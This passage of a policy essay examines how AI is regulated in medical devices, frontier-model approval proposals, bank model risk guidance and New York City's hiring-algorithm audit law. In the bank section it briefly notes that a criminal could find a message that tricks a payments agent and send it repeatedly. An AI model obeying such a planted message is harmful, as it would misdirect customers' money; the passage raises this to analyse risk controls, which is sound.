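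Recalls show some of what goes wrong after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

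A later study makes that link look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. In the raw figures, 7.8 percent of the devices with no clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware, which can break in ways that software can't. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device combining the two had a 4.9 percent chance of recall in its first year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance if it had one. The margins of error were wide and overlapped heavily.

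Recalls are also a poor measure of the failure in the lung example. The new hospital would have to notice that its doctors were finding small collapses the program had missed, count them and report them. If it didn't, the failure would not appear in the recall data.

### Generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. Companies were building such tools, but many kept to uses that the agency does not regulate, such as administrative work. Part of the difficulty is that a chatbot for patients can receive almost any question and answer it in many different ways, whereas a program that checks for collapsed lungs gives one of two answers.

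In September 2025 the agency asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and in November its advisory committee discussed AI for mental health. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes ideas but sets no policy.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades risk on two scales. One is how much the software does by itself, from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. For review before sale, the paper suggests assessing competence in two stages, roughly as medical boards assess doctors. A manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or cases, and then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running the device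 alongside doctors without affecting anyone's care.

Licensing medical AI by examination, as doctors are licensed, would be another borrowed rule. It suits software with too many possible outputs to test one by one. But an examiner can infer a lot from a young doctor's correct answers, because people who can diagnose a difficult case can usually handle the easy ones too. AI models have much more uneven abilities, so a high score is weaker evidence of how they will handle questions that were not on the test. Doctors also have personal reasons to be careful that a program lacks, including the risk of losing their licence.

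Lenz, a consultant on device regulation, has a more basic objection. Manufacturers normally decide what a device must do and then test whether it does. The FDA's paper discusses the tests at length but doesn't explain how a company should set requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients without getting authorisation first. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. This approach is reasonable if monitoring would catch harm quickly, but the record on recalls gives limited reason to think it would.

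Many of these devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and may update at any time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model, and device makers could cite that file with permission. Submitting the file would not get the model approved for any medical use. Supplier updates also make the change control plan harder to use, because a device maker cannot specify in advance changes that its supplier has not told it about.

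The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA is working on guidance but has not issued any.

### Approving frontier models like drugs or aircraft

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean the FDA's review of new drugs, which bars a company from selling a drug until the agency accepts its trial results. Very few AI medical devices have gone through anything so strict. A version of 510(k) for frontier models, the most capable general models, would make little sense, because regulators would check whether a new model resembles an older one, while the main worry is abilities the older one lacked.

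Two works from 2024 examine the stricter kind of approval. *An FDA for AI?*, by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments meeting a minimum standard, and concludes that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs. Salvador is more hopeful in *Certified Safe*, which sets out a full procedure borrowed mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft.

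Under Salvador's plan, a developer would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to describe the model, estimate how the model's abilities will develop and show that agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating where and how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue.

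The list of requirements is Salvador's answer to the problem of endpoints, the outcomes that researchers choose before a trial begins, such as survival after five years. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can choose good endpoints for frontier AI, because nobody can yet list all the serious harms or estimate how likely they are. Salvador accepts much of this and includes writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the plan's five main challenges.

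Even with a clear endpoint, tests can miss rare failures. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses could still produce 1,000 failures. Drug trials have the same statistical limit, but their patients are fairly similar to the people who take the drug later, and neither group is trying to make it fail. People who want to misuse an AI model will search for inputs that the tests missed.

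Defining the product is also harder for AI than for drugs. A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose for a particular illness. Companies other than the developer can retrain a frontier model, connect it to tools and build it into thousands of products, and Carpenter and Ezell cite this spread across many companies as a reason approval fits AI poorly. For medical devices, the FDA handles this by having the manufacturer evaluate the finished product. Salvador would instead evaluate the model itself, and argues that this is manageable because so few companies can afford to train one.

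Whether to test the model or the finished product depends on the harm. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends heavily on the model itself, so it makes sense to test that once, before anyone builds on it. The safety of a medical chatbot's advice depends on its instructions, its users and the doctors supervising it, so someone has to test the finished chatbot. The weakest part of Salvador's definition is its threshold, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Salvador worries that the threshold would catch safe models. It could also miss dangerous ones as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

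The best time to require approval also differs between drugs and AI models. Before it goes on sale, an untested drug endangers few people other than trial volunteers. An AI model can cause trouble while its developer is still working on it, as OpenAI's research model did when it reached the internet. Thieves could also steal it. Carpenter and Ezell add that the harm may spread to people who never used the model. For these reasons, Salvador would require permission before training and monitoring until release. The regulator would then have to make its first decision about a model that doesn't exist yet, using the developer's forecast of what it will be able to do. Salvador also lists unauthorised use inside the company as a main challenge, since it is much harder to see than a public launch.

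The agency would need staff who understood the models well enough to refuse approval. Salvador cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2022. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would also be tempted to leave work to the companies it regulates, because they employ most of the experts. But it would have few models to review, and it could charge for reviews, as the FDA has charged drug companies since 1992. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire people with the right skills.

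Supporters can reply that no agency starts out ready. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962 it began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked as well. On this view, the power to refuse a product comes first, and good tests follow because companies can't sell anything without them.

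Carpenter and Ezell would rather learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve the tests before relying on approval. Salvador's most urgent recommendations are similar: better evaluations, clearer conditions for release and better ways to track computing power. They disagree mostly about whether to give a regulator the power to refuse a model before those are ready. The 1937 case gives only limited support for doing so early, because the company had skipped a test that already existed. Once somebody looked for the poison, a laboratory found it within weeks. Some tests for frontier models also exist, such as tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and a regulator could require them now. For harms that nobody yet knows how to test for, the regulator would have to choose between refusing every model and approving some on weak evidence.

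## Bank model rules and generative AI

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, but American bank regulators seldom have to approve a model before a bank uses it. From 2011, their guidance called for each bank to have its own experts test its models, and bank examiners then checked how well the experts had done it. People outside banking came to see this as a ready-made way to govern AI. In April 2026, the regulators replaced the guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that can take actions such as making a payment).

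### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital they need to survive a recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many relied on models that underestimated how often investments would fail together. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* blames part of the losses on the lack of anyone independent to question those models.

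The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. Model risk management covers how a bank develops, independently validates, monitors and governs the models it relies on.

The guidance defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The input could be an expert's opinion, but the output had to be a number. A model could cause harm if it contained an error, or if it was sound but people used it for the wrong purpose, such as applying a mortgage model to credit cards.

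The guiding principle of the bank guidance was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Challengers need incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved has little incentive to find fault with the approval model, and a skilled validator whom senior managers ignore has no influence. Validators often work for the bank itself, unlike the outside auditors who check a company's accounts. The guidance therefore relied on separate reporting lines, suitable pay and explicit authority to keep validators objective. If they found severe flaws, the bank was supposed to reject the model.

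Validators had three tasks. They judged a model's conceptual soundness by asking whether its theory, data and assumptions suited its purpose. They monitored it in use, which included checking its code, comparing it with other models and tracking how often staff overrode it, since frequent overrides suggest it needs revision. They also compared its predictions with what happened later, which the guidance called outcomes analysis. The regulators expected a bank to review each model at least once a year.

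### Validating a loan model

Suppose a model predicts that 2 percent of a bank's 10,000 loans will default within a year, which is 200 loans. The actual number will differ somewhat by chance. If the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that difference, is

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √196 = 14 loans

At the end of the year, 260 loans have defaulted. The excess is

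(260 − 200) / 14 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations

An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 years, so the model fails. Validators would then look for a cause, such as the bank lending to riskier customers than before. If the model still ranked borrowers correctly, the bank might only need to raise its predictions. Before switching to the corrected model, it should run both versions side by side and compare their predictions with actual results.

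The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because a recession makes many borrowers default together. Suppose the correlation between any two loans' defaults is only 0.001. With 10,000 loans, even this tiny correlation multiplies the variance by about 11:

√(196 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.001)) ≈ 46 loans

Now 260 defaults is only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which could easily be bad luck. A validator who assumes too much correlation will excuse a bad model, and one who assumes too little will reject a good one. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that such tests are not always conclusive, and asked banks to justify both their choice of test and their reading of the result.

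Outcomes analysis suits loans well because the model predicts a number and the bank records every default across thousands of loans.

### Validating an agent that makes payments

Suppose the same bank uses a language model agent to answer customers' questions and initiate payments for them. The agent doesn't make predictions that the bank can later compare with what happened. Before testing it, the bank has to decide what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes it will accept.

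Payments are the easier part, because a payment to the wrong account is plainly a mistake and someone will probably complain. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and the bank accepts an average of one wrong payment a month and investigates when it finds three or more. If mistakes are independent, an agent exactly at the limit will trigger an investigation in about 8 percent of months. An agent with three times the permitted error rate will not trigger one in about 42 percent of months. The bank could wait for more data, but customers would lose money in the meantime.

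Counting mistakes also gives a wrong payment of $40 the same weight as one of $400,000. The mistakes may not be independent either, since a criminal who finds a message that tricks the agent can send it repeatedly. Six months without a mistake is therefore poor evidence of what will happen after someone finds such a message.

Answers to customers are harder to check. If the agent misinforms a customer about an overdraft fee, the customer may never find out, so the bank needs staff to grade a sample of answers. If they read 500 conversations and find ten bad answers, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. This estimate is useful, but it depends on the graders knowing the right answer.

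Conceptual soundness is harder still to assess. A validator can ask why a loan model gives weight to a borrower's income, and the model's developer can explain. A bank that buys a language model usually can't inspect its training data, and even the company that trained it can't fully explain its answers. Monitoring carries over best, because the bank can track how often staff cancel the agent's payments. But an annual review is too slow if the supplier updates the model every few months. Sharma (2026), who leads model risk work at Citigroup, points out in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that such systems can change materially between reviews without anyone formally redeveloping them.

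It was also unclear whether the 2011 guidance covered the agent, because the agent produces words and actions. Sharma thought the definition of a model might be too narrow for agents. The consultancy KPMG, however, thought that AI in general usually was a model, because it has inputs, a calculation and outputs.

### How the guidance became a template

Other countries issued guidance similar to SR 11-7, as the software company MathWorks notes in *SR 11-7*. Britain's bank supervisors published their version in 2023. KPMG recommended the existing model risk guidance as the starting point for governing AI. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists that guidance as a reference in its AI governance framework under the title *SR 11-7*. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association told the White House's science office that existing federal financial regulation was "well-positioned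 to accommodate AI", but it also asked for clearer expectations (CBA, 2025).

All of these recommendations came from finance or the firms that serve it. The clearest step beyond finance came from NIST, the federal standards agency. The playbook for its voluntary AI risk framework, which is for organisations in any industry, suggests using effective challenge to question decisions about the design and use of AI.

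Independent testing is easy to borrow because any organisation can ask people with no stake in a model to test it. But in banking, outside examiners supported the testing team. They could ask for the validation report and issue a formal notice telling the bank to fix a problem. According to RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance documents, examiners treated SR 11-7 as a checklist and issued these notices over missing validation records. A retailer that sets up the same kind of team has no examiner, so the team's influence depends on the managers whose models it criticises. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this an incomplete transfer.

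The original guidance had a weaker legal status than this practice suggests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review and overturn new rules. The decision was about whether that law applied and did not make the guidance binding on banks, although American Banker's article takes it to mean that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory force.

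### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted the old guidance in 2017, replaced it. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The main changes were:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
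| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using theory | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Banks | All those the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
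| Validators | Generally people with no part in developing or using the model | Independent enough to be objective, with less weight on the bank's organisation chart |
| Non-compliance | No statement about criticism | No supervisory criticism |

The agencies explained in a footnote that they excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a model a bank uses to predict defaults. A bank whose AI agent makes payments has to work out suitable controls from its general risk management. The exclusion doesn't exempt the agent from supervision. In another footnote, the agencies keep their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

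The new guidance suits AI better than the old guidance in one respect. It accepts that theory may be a poor way to judge some models, and suggests using measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. This begins to adapt validation to models that are hard to explain, but the guidance excludes the models that are hardest to explain.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for evidence and opinions, and is an early step towards new guidance. The agencies gave no date for the request, as the software vendor CIMCON noted when it advised banks not to wait.

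### What examiners ask now

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that by June 2026 examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published a guide for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, most of them small, so the guide could reach many banks that the federal guidance mostly leaves out. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), the guide contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. Examiners are not required to use it.

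The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is a new name for AI that the agency took from a recent executive order. It covers everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence and does not mean that a system is more capable than people. The OCC wrote the framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed and approved it.

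Its main idea is that a bank can rank a system by what could happen if it failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April definition of a model would not have captured this difference, because it excludes rule-based software for being simple and generative models for being new.

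The framework has sixteen components, many of which would apply directly to the payments agent. Before launch, the bank might write down which accounts the agent can use, what it may do and when it must stop. It might require a person to approve each large payment, which the OCC calls a human in the loop. For small payments, it might have a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that monitoring may cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm. This sensibly addresses the problem of counting payment mistakes, where a good average could hide one disastrous payment.

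The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most large banks will probably do so anyway, since they now know what an examiner may ask. But they have no official standard for a good answer, and an examiner who disliked a bank's answer could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken.

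### A poor fit or looser supervision

The only reason the agencies gave for the exclusion was that generative and agentic AI are new and changing quickly. There is also a good case that the old rules did not suit the technology. The 2011 definition required a numerical output, the annual review assumed a stable model, and outcomes analysis needed predictions that someone could later check. An otherwise critical American Banker article agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful use of them.

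The payments agent also tests the theory of legal transplants, because the rule stayed in its original sector. The banks, examiners and courts were the same, and banks had fifteen years of practice with the guidance. By Berkowitz and colleagues' test of familiarity, the rule should have worked well. It still had problems with the evidence it required and the stability of what it regulated, which suggests that applying a rule to a new technology can cause as much trouble as applying it to a new industry.

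The poor fit explains why the agencies excluded generative AI, but not why they also relaxed the guidance for ordinary loan models, whose validation works much as it did in 2011. If the technology had been the only problem, they could have left the rest of the guidance unchanged.

Other decisions from the same period suggest a general loosening. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations, according to a notice on its page for the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). That year the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation. In May 2026 it described reducing the burden on community banks as a continuing priority (OCC, 2026). The agencies also set a higher threshold for criticizing banks and for escalating those criticisms. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to scrap those policies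 because the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The sentence ruling out criticism is weaker evidence of loosening than it looks, because the agencies adopted a rule in 2021 that examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, and the new text cites that rule. If RiskTemplate is right about examiners' habits, repeating the rule in the model guidance itself could still change what happens during an examination.

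The speed of AI progress also only partly explains the exclusion. Less than seven months later, the OCC wrote sixteen components on AI and planned regular updates to keep up. Canada's banking regulator included AI in its revised model risk guideline, published in 2025 and effective in 2027. So regulators can write something useful about AI in banks. The American agencies seem to have been more reluctant to give banks instructions than to tell examiners what to look for.

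On balance, the federal agencies left generative AI out mainly because the rules fit it poorly, and they made most of the other changes as part of a wider policy of lighter supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, which had excluded agentic AI.

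### Whether the old principles are enough

Some people think banks and examiners need few new ideas. Harker (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still confront the risks while they wait for definitive guidance. Two months before SR 11-7 was replaced, Sharma called governance, independent validation and effective challenge conceptually robust, and warned that abandoning it could leave a vacuum. Sharma preferred more continuous monitoring, clearer standards for explaining models and more attention to banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers.

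The trouble with outcomes analysis weakens this view less than it might seem to, because the 2011 guidance also recommended limits on how a bank used a model, especially where validators lacked data. Suppose the bank caps the agent at $500 a payment and 100 payments an hour, and a separate program enforces both limits. The agent can then lose at most $50,000 an hour, even if nobody understands why it fails. A validator with no stake in the agent's success is the right person to request such a cap, and needs enough influence to get it.

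Validators have less influence when the agent comes from a supplier. FIS and Fiserv provide the basic software that many banks run on. In May 2026 FIS announced a financial crimes agent built with Anthropic, and Fiserv announced plans to build agents with OpenAI, as Meghji describes. A small bank's validators may find a flaw in such an agent, but they can't make the supplier fix it, and changing suppliers can take years. The bank can refuse to use the agent, but this becomes much harder once its daily work depends on it.

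Shared suppliers also bring back the problem of correlated defaults. If hundreds of banks use the same underlying model, one fault could affect all of them on the same day. The 2011 guidance asked each bank to consider how its own models might fail together, but a bank's validators cannot see what other banks are using. Supervisors can see across banks, and they have started to worry. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

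## Financial-style audits of hiring algorithms

A company that sells shares to the American public must hire outside accountants to check its accounts. New York City applied a similar idea to hiring software in 2021 with Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found audits from only 18.

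### Why investors can use a financial audit

Suppose a retailer reports a profit of $10 million. Accounting standards settle questions such as whether a sale counts when the customer orders or when the goods arrive, so two competent auditors should reach similar answers. The auditor can read contracts, count the stock and confirm the retailer's balance with its bank. The accountant in charge of the audit needs a licence and can lose it, and investors can sue the audit firm for misleading them.

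All of this was in place when the audit firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, about half of it for work other than the audit, so Andersen had a strong reason to keep its client happy. Enron collapsed in December 2001. The next year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. Congress also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

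The audited company still pays its auditor, much as manufacturers pay notified bodies in Europe, and auditors still make mistakes. The public knows about these mistakes only because the board inspects auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits examined, although inspectors tend to pick riskier audits.

### What New York requires

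The City Council passed the law by 38 votes to 4. One critic told Fortune (2021) that late changes had weakened it so much that it mostly required employers to follow existing civil rights law. It took effect in July 2023 after two delays.

The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The employer must then get an independent audit, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law does not require an employer to fix or drop a tool after a bad audit, according to *Auditing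 the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

In practice, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Suppose two retailers buy the same program. The first gives the program's score 40 percent of the weight in each decision and gives an interview and references 30 percent each, so the law covers it. The second gives the interview 40 percent and the score 30 percent, so it needs no audit. Applicants and researchers cannot see either retailer's weights.

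The law also left out most of what makes a financial audit informative:

| | Audit of a company's accounts | Bias audit in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Detailed rules for accounts and for auditing them | A minimum set of figures to calculate |
| Auditor | A licensed accountant | Anyone who counts as independent, with no licence |
| Access | Ledgers, contracts, confirmation from banks | Whatever the employer and the software company supply |
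| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor | The law gives applicants no new right to sue |
| Overseer | A federal board inspects auditors | No body inspects auditors |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules let the auditor decide what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the training data or the program's inner workings. Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the auditing industry for a 2024 companion study to *Null Compliance*. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites their work on two common problems, restricted access to data and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

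### The impact ratio

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

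People usually compare the result with 0.8, a threshold from 1978 federal guidelines. Under this "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The rule helped agencies with few staff decide which employers to examine more closely.

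The guidelines included exceptions, mainly because a ratio means little when the numbers are small. Suppose another tool advances 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three. With 45 and 60 out of 100, the ratio is higher, at 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. When the numbers were small, the guidelines allowed agencies to look at results over a longer period or from similar employers.

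There can also be a real problem when the ratio is above 0.8. If a tool advances 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is far too large to be chance and affects 600 women. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference like this could still count as adverse impact if it was significant both statistically and in practice.

### From a rule of thumb to a definition

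In court, a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact. The person suing must choose a suitable comparison group, find a statistically significant gap and show that the employer's practice caused it. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business, and the court may ask whether a less discriminatory one would do. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how computer scientists reduced this process to one number.

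They trace the change to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if the ratio was 0.8 or less. The definition dropped the exceptions and the restriction to employment. It also compared the minority group with the majority rather than with the most successful group. If a tool advances 60 percent of minority applicants and 45 percent of majority applicants, the federal method gives the majority a ratio of 0.75, which calls for a closer look. The 2015 formula gives 1.33, which does not count as disparate impact.

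Programmers then built the 80 percent threshold into software for testing AI systems. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested it. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as how often a system wrongly flags people in each group. IBM's toolkit used it in an example about medical spending, which the hiring guidelines don't cover. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, but one user who wanted one took 80 percent from IBM's toolkit.

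Parity, which published the survey, worked in AI auditing and had an interest in showing that auditing needs experts. Still, anyone can check the toolkits' documentation. The survey has weaker evidence about consequences, since it counts downloads but does not identify a company that broke the law by trusting the number.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the law professor Andrew Selbst and four colleagues called this kind of mistake the portability trap. Someone takes a technical solution designed for one social setting and uses it in another, where it may mislead or harm people. Programmers are especially prone to this because they learn to value code that works for many tasks. Two of Selbst's colleagues on the paper, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also co-written the 2015 paper. Watson's explanation of legal borrowing fits this case well,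 since the 0.8 threshold had the authority of federal law and programmers didn't have to choose one themselves.

New York avoided part of the problem by requiring employers to publish the ratio without declaring that 0.8 was fair. But employers' lawyers know the threshold, and a published ratio of 0.75 could help someone sue.

### Few audits, and mostly good results

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about a hiring tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

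These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and some may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Others may have decided that the law did not cover them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell students, so the results may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

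Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said many, perhaps most, tools on the market violated the rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer posted an audit with low ratios for two groups, then took it down before the students began their search.

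This contrast is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because the students counted ratios and the auditors were talking about tools. The 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports, about 30 in each, so nine low ratios could come from one tool or from as many as nine. The auditors were also giving an impression rather than a measurement. Even so, employers had a clear reason to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

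That reason has probably weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, but the order also weakened the threat of such cases, which was the city's main way to make employers act on a bad audit.

The reports left out about 20 percent of the ratios because the city lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The rule makes statistical sense, as the example with ten men and ten women shows, but the omissions mostly affected indigenous groups, so applicants from the groups with the least data learn the least from the audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, lists unreliable data and the limited range of groups covered among the main challenges their auditing firm faced when it automated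 the required calculations.

### Enforcement and the changes of 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called this system ineffective. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department had received two complaints about hiring tools. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

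The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods. None of these was a proven violation. The comparison also excludes employers that posted no audit.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells audits of hiring algorithms. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to get more help from the city's technology office. It cited limited resources and declined to search routinely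 for violations that nobody had complained about.

A new city government has since given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior federal consumer protection official, has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a separate bill would create an AI office with its own complaint portal. Under both measures, employers would still decide whether the audit requirement covers them, so the extra staff could still spend much of their time finding out who has to comply.

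### A first step and possible repairs

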